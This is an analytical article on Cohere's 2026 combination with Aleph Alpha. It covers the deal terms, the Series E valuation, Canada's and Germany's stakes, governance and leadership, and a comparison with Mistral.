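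These refinements change the price of Aleph Alpha by at most 15 per cent. The price depends far more on whether investors would pay $20 billion for the combined company, which changes it by a factor of two and a half. Schwarz Group's 20 per cent stake in Aleph Alpha becomes 2 per cent of the new Cohere, worth $400 million at the headline value and about $155 million at the older price. If Jonas Andrulis, the co-founder who left, still owned his 28 per cent, it would be worth $560 million or about $220 million at those two values. The first real test of the $20 billion value came in October, when Cohere announced the initial close of its Series E at what Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calls a prospective valuation of C$35.7 billion.

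### Merger or takeover

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that Aidan Gomez told journalists in Berlin, "This merger enables us to grow faster," but their report began by stating that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha. Disagreement over whether to call the deal a merger or a purchase has continued since.

The companies and the German government presented the deal as a union of two partners. The press release calls it a "transatlantic alliance", and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, joked that the company would have "German-Canadian citizenship", according to heise online. A spokesperson for his ministry told the Financial Times that the deal would help keep the AI systems used by public authorities under domestic control. This description is partly accurate, since Aleph Alpha's owners were to stay on as shareholders instead of taking cash and leaving, and the two companies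 planned to pool their engineers and computing power. At the signing in September, Gomez spoke of a "Canadian-German champion", and Cohere promised governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty in its press release.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told the Canadian outlet BetaKit that Cohere was "Canadian-founded, Canadian-headquartered, and built on Canadian research excellence". That description is hard to reconcile with the idea of a company with dual citizenship.

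The terms reported in April look like a takeover. Cohere's shareholders were to own 90% of the combined company, which would keep Cohere's name and chief executive. A source familiar with the deal told BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger player, was buying Aleph Alpha. The source also said that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada. This anonymous source may have been trying to reassure Canadians that their company was not the one being sold, so the account deserves some skepticism.

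Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Reuters that Cohere was bringing Aleph Alpha into the company and would merge the two. His statement describes both an acquisition and a merger, but in the first half one company clearly absorbs the other. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, described the deal similarly. She told Hemmadi that it was a faster way to scale Cohere in the region and added, "If it goes well, absolutely we should repeat." Companies do not usually plan to repeat a merger of equals. Hemmadi compares the approach with that of Canadian software firms such as OpenText and Lightspeed, which expanded by buying other businesses.

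hightechinvesting makes the fullest argument for calling it a takeover. The newsletter advises investors to look past the wording to ownership, control and the flow of capital, and observes that Schwarz Group, Aleph Alpha's most important German backer, was putting its new money into Cohere. It accepts that the deal might legally be a merger but calls it a bailout and compares it to a fire sale.

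The evidence supports the first part of that argument better than the second. Aleph Alpha had failed to become a German rival to OpenAI, and it was losing money. But it still had enough cash for two to three years, whereas a seller in a fire sale has to take whatever it can get. Its owners were to receive shares worth nearly 12 times the €142.8 million they had paid in at the headline value, and about 4.5 times at Cohere's older price. Those are good returns on paper, although the owners would not be able to sell the shares readily.

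Thomas Hutton, an analyst at Forrester, takes a middle position. He told ITPro that the deal was technically an acquisition but that the two sides would probably share the real power, with Cohere supplying the engineering and commercial leadership and the German side providing capital and political backing. He is probably right about Schwarz Group, which was to be the lead investor, the cloud provider and a large customer. But Schwarz Group's influence would come from its money and data centres, which it could have offered Cohere without a merger. Aleph Alpha's owners would have only their 10 per cent. Company law commonly requires a majority of two thirds or three quarters for the biggest decisions, and if each share carries one vote, Cohere's shareholders could reach either threshold without them.

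In economic terms, Cohere was taking over Aleph Alpha, although "merger" fairly describes the mechanism, since one company issues shares to the other's owners and the two businesses combine. International accounting standards require the companies in any such combination to identify one of them as the acquirer, whatever they call the deal.

The price paid for Aleph Alpha can look low or very high, depending on what the $20 billion means. In a takeover, the sellers normally expect a control premium, an extra payment for giving up control of their company. If Cohere was worth $7 billion and Aleph Alpha €609 million, a 10 per cent stake gave Aleph Alpha's owners a premium of only about 6 per cent. If investors would already have valued Cohere alone at $18 billion, while Aleph Alpha was still worth €609 million, the premium was more than 170 per cent.

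The ownership split also affects the claim to sovereignty. The Next Web reasonably asks whether a company with 90 per cent Canadian ownership can count as European sovereign AI, but the percentage is wrong. The 90 per cent was to go to Cohere's shareholders, who include American companies such as Nvidia and AMD. For Canadians to hold a majority of the combined company, as BetaKit's source promised, they would need more than 55.6 per cent of Cohere before the merger, unless they also owned part of Aleph Alpha. Cohere may meet that test, but it has not published its shareholders and their stakes. The promise may also refer to votes, which founders of technology companies often keep through a special class of shares.

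German officials had the most practical reason to care about the split. The Financial Times reported that Berlin planned to favour sovereign AI in public procurement and would probably become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders help a supplier win others. A minister can defend such orders more easily if the supplier is partly German than if it is a foreign company that bought a German rival. But a 10 per cent stake could not by itself keep research in Heidelberg or stop a later sale of Cohere to an American buyer. Germany would need binding commitments to secure either.

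## September 2026: the signed agreement and its published terms

Aidan Gomez announced the signing on the morning of 16 September, on stage at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. Aleph Alpha's co-founder, Samuel Weinbach, was also on stage and, according to BetaKit, said yes when asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere issued the press release at 10:25 that morning, datelined Toronto and Heidelberg. The companies called the contract a "definitive business combination agreement", a term lawyers use for both mergers and purchases.

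### What signing added to the April plan

The contract made the planned merger binding. Aleph Alpha is a GmbH, a German private limited company, and under German law a promise to transfer shares in a GmbH generally binds an owner only if a notary has recorded it. An ordinary letter of intent, if the companies signed one in April, would not have obliged Aleph Alpha's owners to transfer their shares. Cohere does announce deals at the letter-of-intent stage, as it did on its website with its planned purchase of the cybersecurity firm AISLE.

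The deal also seems to have had fewer conditions left by September. In April it needed the approval of Aleph Alpha's shareholders as well as the authorities. In September Cohere described it as subject to "final regulatory approvals" and did not mention shareholders. Aleph Alpha's shareholders had probably approved the deal by then. This would not have required many of them to agree, since Schwarz Group and the departed co-founder Jonas Andrulis together held nearly half the shares earlier in the year. However, neither company seems to have announced a vote, so the inference that shareholders had approved the deal rests on the change in wording.

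Otherwise, the September announcement mostly added details about personnel and locations. It named two future executives, identified Berlin as the German headquarters and gave Heidelberg a role. The companies also promised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and investment in both home countries, though the release's summary didn't say how much they would invest.

### The name, the offices and the staff

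The combined company will use the Cohere name worldwide. According to Deutscher, Aleph Alpha will trade under its own name until regulators have cleared the deal. In early October Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry, as "sovereign AI made in Germany". Cohere will have to decide whether to keep marketing it that way.

The phrase "operating globally as Cohere" in the release describes a brand. Aleph Alpha GmbH could continue under its old name as a subsidiary, employing people and holding contracts, while its customers see only the Cohere logo.

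In the release, Cohere commits less firmly to office locations than most of the press coverage suggests. It states that the company will have headquarters, research and development centres and leadership roles in both Canada and Germany, but it gives only "plans" for headquarters in Berlin and Toronto and for keeping Heidelberg as a research centre. The release alone therefore does not commit Cohere to keeping Heidelberg, though the contract may be stricter.

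The choice of Berlin is a demotion for Heidelberg, where Aleph Alpha has had its headquarters since 2019. (BetaKit calls the company Berlin-based, but its registered office is in Heidelberg.) The most likely reason for choosing Berlin is that Cohere hopes to sell to the federal ministries there.

Aleph Alpha has research to continue in Heidelberg. In September 2024 the company introduced T-Free, a model design meant to help language models learn rare knowledge and languages with little written material, according to its *About Us*. Deutscher mentions two later projects: a software library that can double how fast large language models produce answers, and a method for preventing invented answers when a model works from documents it has looked up. It is unclear how many researchers Cohere intends to keep in Heidelberg, for how long, and whether product and sales staff there would move to Berlin.

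Cohere expects the deal to bring its workforce to more than 1,000. If Aleph Alpha still had the roughly 200 people it had in April, Cohere had about 800, up from 450 in August 2025, perhaps partly through other purchases such as Reliant AI. Aleph Alpha's staff would make up about a fifth of the combined workforce, while its owners were reportedly due to get a tenth of the shares.

Aleph Alpha's headcount fell from more than 300 in July 2025 (Aleph Alpha, 2025) to 200. The new management cut about 50 jobs, which is only about half of that fall, so many other employees must have left without being replaced, unless the two figures count different groups of people. Gomez promised in April that the German workforce would grow. The figure of 1,000 in the September release does not commit him to that, because it is a total for the whole company on the day of closing. Cohere could reach and stay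 above it while hiring only in Canada.

### What two headquarters do and do not settle

A company can call almost any office a headquarters, and Cohere already had two before the signing. Its job advertisement *Senior Manager, People Operations* describes the company as "co-headquartered in Toronto and San Francisco", with an office in Germany among its others. By September, Berlin had replaced San Francisco in the description.

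The change makes commercial sense because Cohere sells independence from American providers, but its legal effect is smaller. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies within US jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad, and Cohere probably remains within that jurisdiction as long as it does business from San Francisco and New York. Customers who run its models on their own machines face less risk because Cohere does not hold their data.

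The parent company's country of incorporation matters more than its stated headquarters, because that country's law governs shareholders' rights and directors' duties. The parent is almost certainly Cohere Inc., because Aleph Alpha's owners are to receive Cohere shares and neither company has announced a new holding company that would own both.

That parent is probably incorporated in Canada, since Ottawa treats Cohere as a national champion and the company promised to stay Canadian-owned. Neither fact confirms it, though, and "Inc." is common in company names in both Canada and the United States. If the parent is Canadian, it also matters which law it is incorporated under, because the federal corporations act requires at least a quarter of the directors to be resident Canadians and Ontario's does not. Aleph Alpha is on the commercial register in Mannheim, with its seat in Heidelberg and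 Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri as managing directors.

Tax residence also depends on where the company is incorporated and managed. Canada treats a company incorporated there as resident for tax. Germany does so if a company has either its legal seat or its top management in the country, so a nominal headquarters in Berlin would not by itself make the parent resident there. If Cohere's executives made their everyday decisions in Berlin, German tax authorities could claim the parent as a resident too, and the two governments would have to settle its residence under their tax treaty. Aleph Alpha GmbH will owe German tax on its own profits in any case.

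Both companies were losing money in 2025, so for now there are no profits to tax. The Canadian and German governments will collect more tax from employees' wages than from the company. The number of jobs in each country is therefore a better measure of what each government gets than the number of headquarters.

Neither company appears to have published who will sit on the combined board or where it will meet. The membership matters more than the location, since directors can join by video. Lead investors in funding rounds commonly ask for a seat, so Schwarz Group may well have a director at Cohere. Aleph Alpha's own board, which heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* described as advisory, is unlikely to carry over, because a board that advises a company on behalf of several owners has little to do once there is only one.

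Employees will not automatically gain board seats either. German law gives staff a third of the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 500 employees in Germany. Aleph Alpha is well below that threshold, and the rule would apply to the German subsidiary's board, not a Canadian parent's.

### Who will run the company

Gomez remains chief executive. Two people from Aleph Alpha join his leadership team on the day of closing, Scheer as chief operating officer and Weinbach as chief research officer.

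Scheer studied political science at Heidelberg University and led the start-up fable+ from 2013, according to The Org's directory profile *Ilhan Scheer*. The start-up sold software that analysed workplace culture and team performance. After the consultancy Accenture bought it, Scheer led Accenture's global product unit for AI and "decision intelligence". He joined Aleph Alpha as chief growth officer in August 2025 and became co-chief executive on 1 January 2026, less than four months before the merger plan became public.

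Cohere describes his new job as leading the company's "global operating model and organizational scaling". This means he will have to combine the two companies, and any others Cohere buys, into one organisation. He has been through one such integration before, on the seller's side. The Org lists him at Accenture from March 2021 and at fable+ until January 2023, which suggests that Accenture took nearly two years to absorb the much smaller company.

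Weinbach was an AI specialist at the consultancy Deloitte before he and Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha, and he is the only one of the two still there. His new title makes it unclear who directs research at Cohere. The company already has a chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, who used to run Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, as PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency* notes. The companies have not published the reporting lines. Pineau may keep overall charge of AI, with Weinbach running the laboratories under her, or both may report to Gomez. Weinbach's title would do little for Heidelberg unless he also controls a research budget.

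Aleph Alpha had two co-chief executives and two co-chief research officers, and Cohere has announced a role for one of each. The other co-chief executive, Spörri, and the other co-chief research officer, Yasser Jadidi, have no announced role after closing.

Before joining Aleph Alpha, Spörri ran Lidl's online business and sat on a divisional board at Schwarz Digits. When he and Scheer took over from Andrulis in October 2025, heise online described them both as managers with close ties to Schwarz Group, though Spörri's connection is much clearer than Scheer's. He could stay on as managing director of the German subsidiary, return to Schwarz Group or leave. Schwarz Group's influence over the combined company will come from its shares, its money and its cloud service, so none of these outcomes would necessarily weaken it.

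Two of the top posts go to Aleph Alpha's people, which is generous for a company whose owners reportedly get a tenth of the shares. But the release does not tie either post to a German office, and executives can be replaced. The promise of "leadership roles" for Canada and Germany does not guarantee that particular people will hold them.

### What the companies did not publish

Listed companies usually have to publish the main terms of a merger of this size, and in the United States often the contract itself. Cohere and Aleph Alpha are both private and can keep theirs to themselves. Neither the companies' public statements nor the press reports on the signing appear to give any of the following:

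- the price, or any value for either company;
- the exchange ratio, and whether Aleph Alpha's owners get a fixed number of shares or a fixed percentage at closing;
- the seats on the board, and any votes or vetoes that go with particular shares;
- a break fee, which one side pays the other if the deal fails for reasons set out in the contract;
- the date after which either side may walk away if the deal has not closed;
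- any period during which Aleph Alpha's owners may not sell their new shares;
- guarantees of jobs, or the treatment of share options held by Aleph Alpha's staff;
- guarantees to existing customers.

The exchange ratio is the most important of these for Aleph Alpha's owners because Cohere was about to sell new shares in its Series E. If the contract gives the owners a fixed number of Cohere shares, that sale would dilute their stake.

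A large break fee would be hard for Aleph Alpha to pay. Such fees are often a few per cent of the price, and three per cent of the $2 billion reported for Aleph Alpha is $60 million, or about €50 million. The company had €67.8 million in the bank at the end of 2025. If the contract contains a large fee, Cohere is more likely to owe it, for instance if a regulator blocks the deal. There may also be no fee, because sellers usually agree to one to reassure a buyer that a rival bid won't win over thousands of scattered shareholders, and Aleph Alpha has only a few major shareholders.

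Staff have some legal protection whether or not a press release mentions it. If Cohere takes over the shares of Aleph Alpha GmbH, the employer stays the same, so employment contracts continue and German dismissal rules still apply. Those rules make job cuts slower and more expensive but don't prevent them, and they don't stop Cohere from hiring elsewhere as people in Heidelberg leave.

Aleph Alpha had multi-year framework contracts with the German Federal Employment Agency and with BWI, which provides IT services to the armed forces. The company that signed them would still exist after closing, so the contracts would normally continue unless they let the customer withdraw when the supplier changes owner. The product is at greater risk, because Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI and Cohere's North are both platforms on which organisations build AI applications, and a merged company has little reason to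 develop two. Pineau said in April that it was too early to decide what would happen to Aleph Alpha's technology, and the companies do not seem to have announced a decision since.

When Cohere bought Reliant AI in the spring, Baker McKenzie named the customers Cohere would gain, including the drug maker GSK, and said Reliant's technology would become part of a Cohere product, North for Pharma. Aleph Alpha's customers have received no comparable statement about PhariaAI.

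After closing, the commercial register in Mannheim should fill one gap in the public record by showing which legal entity owns Aleph Alpha and where that entity is registered. A GmbH has to file a list of its shareholders with the register whenever its owners change, and anyone can look it up, but the entry will not show what Cohere paid.

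## October 2026: the Series E round and the new valuation

Cohere was negotiating the price of its new shares in the same weeks as it finished the merger contract. BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) cites a September Globe and Mail report that Cohere was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers, at a valuation of $20 billion. The Chinese finance site 东方财富网 had carried the news by 12 September, in *加拿大人工智能公司Cohere正在进行深度谈判* (2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed four days later, so both sides probably knew roughly what investors were being asked to pay.

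The round Cohere announced on 29 October was larger, with a target of up to C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. Cohere's announcement (2026) describes that day's step as an "initial close", in which the first investors commit their money on agreed terms and the company goes on selling shares to others, usually at the same price. This is separate from the closing of the merger, which was still to come.

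Schwarz Group led the round. Dina (2026) reports in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere's record C$7bn Series E* that the Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital joined as new investors, while Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. Cohere put its valuation at C$35.7 billion and called the round the largest private financing raised by a Canadian technology company. The round will set that record only if Cohere sells most of the shares on offer.

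### How much money was committed

Cohere declined to say how much of the C$7 billion it had secured, but its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Taken literally, that means more than C$3.5 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is in the middle of the range reported in September. The September talks may have been about the money in place by the first close, with the rest of the C$7 billion added later as a target.

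The amounts are public for only two of the investors. Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion. Schwarz Group had pledged €500 million (about $600 million) in April, and the Chinese newswire 财联社, in *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), counts that pledge as part of this round, so it was not an additional investment.

The German news agency dpa first reported in a headline that Schwarz Group was investing "Milliarden" (billions) in Cohere. dpa then replaced the word with "groß" (heavily), explaining in the corrected story on BÖRSE ONLINE that the investors' individual shares of the round were not public. Schwarz may have raised its commitment since April, but no published figure supports the claim of billions.

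Canada's maximum investment and Schwarz Group's pledge total about C$2.4 billion, or 35 per cent of the target. If Chadwick is right that most of the target has been raised, at least another C$1.1 billion came from Nvidia, Bell and the other investors, or from Schwarz beyond its pledge. Canada's maximum is nearly twice Schwarz's $600 million pledge, although Schwarz is the lead investor. Either Schwarz has added substantially to its pledge, or it leads the round in the sense that it negotiated the terms. Part of the pledge may not buy shares, since the Financial Times reported in April that it included research funding.

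### What C$35.7 billion measures

That day, Bloomberg reported a different figure for the same price, $20.5 billion. Chadwick said this was the pre-money valuation, according to 财联社.

The exchange rate that day shows that C$35.7 billion is the post-money value of a full round. Bloomberg converted Canada's C$1.6 billion to $1.14 billion, or about C$1.40 to the US dollar. Subtracting the C$7 billion of new cash from C$35.7 billion leaves a pre-money value of C$28.7 billion. At C$1.40, that is $20.5 billion, which matches Chadwick's number. If C$35.7 billion were the pre-money value, he should have said about $25.5 billion.

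The C$35.7 billion figure is a post-money value that Cohere reaches only if it sells all C$7 billion of new shares. If it sold only half, the post-money value would be C$32.2 billion at the same share price. Trinh (2026) writes in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* that Cohere "has a valuation of $36 billion" in Canadian dollars, but this was premature at the initial close.

The pre-money value is also within 3 per cent of the $20 billion that newspapers reported for the combined company in April. The April figure was most likely already a pre-money value for the Series E, either one that the two companies had used for the share exchange or one that Cohere hoped investors would accept. This is an inference from the similarity of the two figures, and neither company has confirmed it. The investors may also have started from a figure that the press had been repeating for six months.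 Still, the similarity makes it less likely that the $20 billion was a post-money value, because the pre-money value would then have been only $15 billion to $18 billion in April, depending on the size of the round, and would have had to rise to about $20 billion by October.

For Aleph Alpha's owners, a tenth of the combined business could have been worth as little as $780 million in April, based on the last price paid for Cohere's shares. By the end of October, investors had committed money at nearly three times that price. A tenth of the new C$28.7 billion valuation is C$2.87 billion, or just over $2 billion.

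### Whether the valuation counts Aleph Alpha

The merger had not closed when Cohere announced the round. BetaKit wrote that day that Cohere was "in the final steps" of acquiring Aleph Alpha. None of the reports specifies whether the valuation covers Cohere alone or the combined company.

The new valuation more likely covers both companies. Investors who buy into a company that has promised to issue shares normally count those shares when they calculate the price per share, because otherwise the new shares would dilute their stake a few weeks later. The April figure was also for the combined group, and a price for Cohere alone would probably have differed from it by more than 3 per cent.

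The difference is modest in any case. Suppose that the C$28.7 billion covers only Cohere's existing shares and that Aleph Alpha's owners receive one new share for every nine of those. Their shares would be worth C$3.2 billion, or about $2.3 billion, instead of just over $2 billion. (Cohere also bought the Czech cybersecurity firm AISLE in October. If it paid in shares, they belong in the count too.)

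### What the round does to the 90/10 split

The calculation below assumes that Cohere and Aleph Alpha fixed the reported 90/10 split before the round, that Aleph Alpha's owners get a set number of shares, and that the valuation includes those shares. It also treats the whole C$7 billion as payment for shares.

On those assumptions, the round dilutes all existing shareholders in the same proportion. Their shares are worth C$28.7 billion of the C$35.7 billion total, or 80.4 per cent. Aleph Alpha's owners hold a tenth of that stake, or 8.0 per cent of the company, and Cohere's earlier shareholders hold 72.4 per cent. The table also shows the results if the round stops halfway, and for the less likely case that C$35.7 billion is the pre-money valuation.

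| | Post-money, full C$7 billion | Same share price, only C$3.5 billion raised | Pre-money, full C$7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's earlier shareholders | 72.4% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| Aleph Alpha's owners | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Series E investors | 19.6% | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Value of Aleph Alpha's owners' stake | C$2.87 billion | C$2.87 billion | C$3.57 billion |

In the first column, the percentage held by Aleph Alpha's owners falls by a fifth, but the value of their shares does not fall. If the contract instead promises them 10 per cent of all shares at closing, their stake would be worth C$3.57 billion in a company worth C$35.7 billion. That is about $500 million more than under a fixed number of shares, and it would come from Cohere's other shareholders, possibly including the new ones. Investors putting in this much money will have read the clause, and they probably insisted on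 knowing the number of shares in advance.

Schwarz Group's stake of roughly 20 per cent in Aleph Alpha becomes 1.6 per cent of the enlarged Cohere. If all of its $600 million buys shares, that adds about 2.4 per cent, for a total near 4 per cent, plus whatever it held in Cohere before. Issuing the shares for the second stake slightly dilutes the first, so Schwarz had less reason than Aleph Alpha's other owners to contest the dilution.

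### Canada's stake

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the government's investment at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. C$1.6 billion would buy 4.5 per cent of Cohere at the full post-money value. BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) describes the investment as probably the largest equity investment the federal government has made in a single private technology company.

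The government did not hand over the money that day, although some headlines suggested it had. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes a commitment of "up to" C$1.6 billion, paid in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its side of the bargain. Cohere promised to:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
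- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and its Canadian headquarters;
- pay for research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
- go on working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The third promise, to "maintain" Canadian incorporation, implies that the company is already incorporated in Canada, which the merger announcement left unclear. Berlin can still be a headquarters under the two-headquarters arrangement with Germany, but moving the parent company there would break an agreement with a shareholder.

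The promised C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure costs slightly more than the government's whole investment. Cohere would have bought some of it anyway, perhaps partly in Canada. Trinh reports a broader plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, so the C$1.7 billion may already have been budgeted.

Ottawa has not said publicly what happens if Cohere misses a target. Venture capitalists who spoke to BetaKit wanted to know what the milestones were and what control the government had obtained. If Ottawa can withhold later payments, part of the C$1.6 billion is closer to an option than a purchase, and counting all of it as committed overstates how much Cohere had secured in October.

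### The price compared with Mistral's

Mistral is the closest comparison, because it also sells independence from American and Chinese suppliers. It wrote in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that its €3 billion round in September valued it at more than €21 billion post-money. Cohere's C$35.7 billion valuation is practically the same, at about €21.2 billion using the rate of $1.20 to the euro that Cohere and Aleph Alpha used in April.

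Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said on the day of the announcement, "We now have the largest AI company outside the United States and China." Whether this is true by valuation depends on the exchange rate and on whether the round raises its full amount. Without the new cash, Mistral was worth about €18 billion and Cohere about €17 billion at the April rate. But dpa converted C$7 billion to €4.7 billion, which implies a much weaker euro, and at that rate Cohere is worth more than Mistral, at about €19 billion.

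A revenue comparison requires an estimate for Cohere. Dina reports that the company's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to the end of September 2026. Cohere ended 2025 at $240 million. If it grew by 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, as its memo to investors indicated, its recurring revenue rose from about $160 million to about $425 million over the twelve months to September 2026. Sacra puts recurring revenue at $62 million at the end of 2024, which implies slower quarterly growth during 2025 and a slightly higher September 2026 figure of around $450 million.

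On the lower estimate, investors valued Cohere at 48 times its recurring revenue before the new cash and 60 times after it. Mistral would have needed recurring revenue of about $450 million in September to have the same multiple as Cohere before its own new cash. Cohere was the more expensive of the two relative to recurring revenue only if Mistral had more than that.

The customer counts are less helpful than they look. Mistral was working with more than 125 large companies, according to Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026), and Cohere reported 300 customers, a twentyfold increase in a year. That would mean Cohere had 15 customers in autumn 2025, when it already had about $160 million in recurring revenue. Revenue grew less than threefold while customer numbers grew twentyfold, so the average customer now brings in less than a seventh of what it did.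 Cohere may have signed up many small clients, or it may count only buyers of a particular product.

### Is the price justified?

The first argument for the price is growth. Recurring revenue more than quadrupled between August 2025 and September 2026, while the post-money multiple fell from 68 to about 60, so investors in this round paid slightly less for each dollar of sales than those of the previous summer. About 85 per cent of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, in which customers run the models in environments they control. Sacra notes that large clients such as Oracle, Fujitsu and the Royal Bank of Canada have signed contracts for several years, and a bank that has built its internal tools on one supplier's models does not replace them quickly. Samsung Electronics also led a round that valued Mistral at about the same price, which suggests that Cohere's valuation was not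 just a product of Canadian politics.

But the headline growth of 165 per cent obscures an apparent slowdown. The pace in the memo was 50 per cent a quarter, which compounds to more than 400 per cent a year. Cohere's rise from $240 million to between $425 million and $450 million in the first three quarters of 2026 works out to only 21 to 24 per cent a quarter. At the old pace, it would have passed $800 million by the end of September. Its growth rate seems to have roughly halved between the memo in February and the round in October, while the price per share held at the level reported in April.

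Cohere would need roughly $2.5 billion of recurring revenue to be worth $25.5 billion if investors eventually value it at ten times that revenue, which is generous for an established software company. At this year's pace of growth, that would take a little over two years, and investors in this round would then only break even. Companies rarely sustain such a pace as they grow, and training new models could use up the $5 billion long before then.

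The other explanation for the price is political demand. Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, had said a year earlier, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." A government that wants jobs, data centres and a domestic supplier can rationally pay more for a share than a pension fund, which doesn't get those benefits. Carney said that Canada was investing on a "commercial basis", and the presence of private investors partly supports that claim. Yet the investment came with conditions about jobs and headquarters that a purely commercial investor would have no reason to set. BetaKit reports that policy specialists, without citing a price, questioned whether the government should be choosing winners and why it had bet so much on this one.

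The same objection partly applies to Mistral's round. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), so public money helped to set both prices. Several of Cohere's private backers also have other interests in the company. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere's models run on, Bell is a customer, and Schwarz Group is both an owner of Aleph Alpha and the cloud provider for the German business. Each might accept a high share price for the sake of the other relationship. Bullhound Capital and Inovia have fewer obvious reasons to overpay. The size of their investments would be the best evidence on the question, but it is not public.

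Political demand probably explains much of the price, but the price may still be right. Governments are customers as well as shareholders, and if they keep buying sovereign AI, that revenue will be as real as revenue from a bank. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has said that Cohere will not be the last technology company in which Ottawa takes a stake. Germany took a stake the following month, for one euro and in exchange for special rights, so its purchase is not evidence about the price. An election or a trade agreement can end this kind of demand, and an investor paying 48 times revenue is betting that it will last for many years.

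### The fall in AI shares

Shares in listed AI companies fell sharply in November, days after Cohere announced its new valuation. Cohere's valuation stayed the same because its shares do not trade on an exchange, so its stability is not evidence of resilience.

The fall makes the rest of the round harder to sell. Investors still deciding in November could buy shares in listed AI companies for less than in October, so they had more reason to ask Cohere for a discount. Cohere could keep its price and raise less than C$7 billion, or sell the remaining shares for less. If it lowered the price, early investors often have a right to extra shares as compensation, which would dilute everyone without that right, perhaps including Aleph Alpha's owners.

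It is much weaker evidence about whether investors overpaid in October. Many of the companies whose shares fell are chipmakers, whereas Cohere buys computing power. If Cohere's pre-money value dropped by a quarter, to about $15.4 billion, the stake of Aleph Alpha's owners would be worth about $1.5 billion, still at least twice the estimates of their company's value before the deal. Their percentage would not change if they are due a fixed number of shares.

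A stock-market listing would replace these estimates with a daily price. BetaKit's 23 November article *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* discusses whether Cohere will seek one.

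## November 2026: Germany's one-euro stake and special rights

### The safeguards promised in September

On the day the merger contract was signed, Cohere promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in the summary at the top of its press release, without defining them. The version on Cohere's own website has a different summary that does not mention these safeguards. In April, Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, had similarly told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that the company would commit to working with European infrastructure and would "maintain the sovereignty requirements that are being addressed in Europe".

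On 26 November, Germany's digital ministry confirmed a report in the magazine Der Spiegel that the federal government will take a stake in Cohere for one euro and receive far-reaching special rights. The finance ministry has approved the purchase, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), which draws on material from the news agency dpa. A spokesperson for the digital ministry said Germany was getting "concrete governance guarantees that safeguard the goal of digital sovereignty".

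That is close enough to the September wording that both probably describe the same arrangement. If so, the negotiators had settled at least its outline before the companies signed, and the German state's consent was part of the deal from the start. But the ministry may simply have borrowed the companies' language.

### What Germany gets for its euro

According to the spokesperson, Cohere commits to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and development, and investment there. In dpa's account, the ministry gave no numbers, dates or places, so "securing" jobs could mean keeping the roughly 200 that Aleph Alpha had in April or adding to them, and the research need not be in Heidelberg. Still, a commitment to a government is firmer than the "plans" for Berlin and Heidelberg in the September release.

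The one-euro price is symbolic. At October's valuation, one euro would buy less than a twenty-billionth of Cohere. If the company has 100 million shares, each costs more than €200, so Germany cannot be paying the same price per share as the other investors.

The reports do not specify which legal entity will issue the share. It is probably the Canadian parent, but it could be the German subsidiary, since one euro is the smallest face value that German law allows for a share in a GmbH and all of Aleph Alpha's shares have that face value. A special share in the subsidiary might let the state resist the closure of the Heidelberg laboratory, but would give it no say over a sale of the parent.

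### How one share can carry large powers

Company law normally ties power to the number of shares, but it lets the owners agree on something else. The most durable method is to create a separate class of shares with its own powers, of which the company issues only one. The owners do this by amending the company's articles, which bind all present and future shareholders, to create the class and list the decisions that need its consent. Because the holder of the single share is the only voter in the class, even owners of 99.99 per cent of the company cannot outvote the holder on those decisions. Under Canada's federal corporations act, removing the class's rights also requires a separate vote of the class, so the holder can block that too.

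In Germany, a company's articles can also give a named shareholder a power that lawyers call a *Sonderrecht* (special right). The majority cannot take it away without that shareholder's consent. dpa uses the plural, *Sonderrechte*, for what Germany is getting from Cohere, though in a news report the word may mean any kind of privilege.

A shareholder agreement is a simpler option, a contract between some or all of the owners, usually with the company as a party. It can stay secret. It generally binds only those who sign it, so new investors have to sign too if they are to be bound. The ministry's statement that the company "commits itself" sounds more like a contract than a class of shares, but governments often use both.

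The table lists the rights that a government or large investor usually asks for, and which of them the ministry has confirmed.

| Right | What it allows the holder to do | Germany's position at Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by the company | Demand that it keep promises about jobs, research or investment | Confirmed, without figures |
| Veto over a sale | Stop a buyer from acquiring the company or certain assets | Not confirmed |
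| Veto over relocation | Keep a headquarters, laboratory or legal seat where it is | Not confirmed |
| Board seat | Appoint a director, who votes on budgets and executives | Not confirmed |
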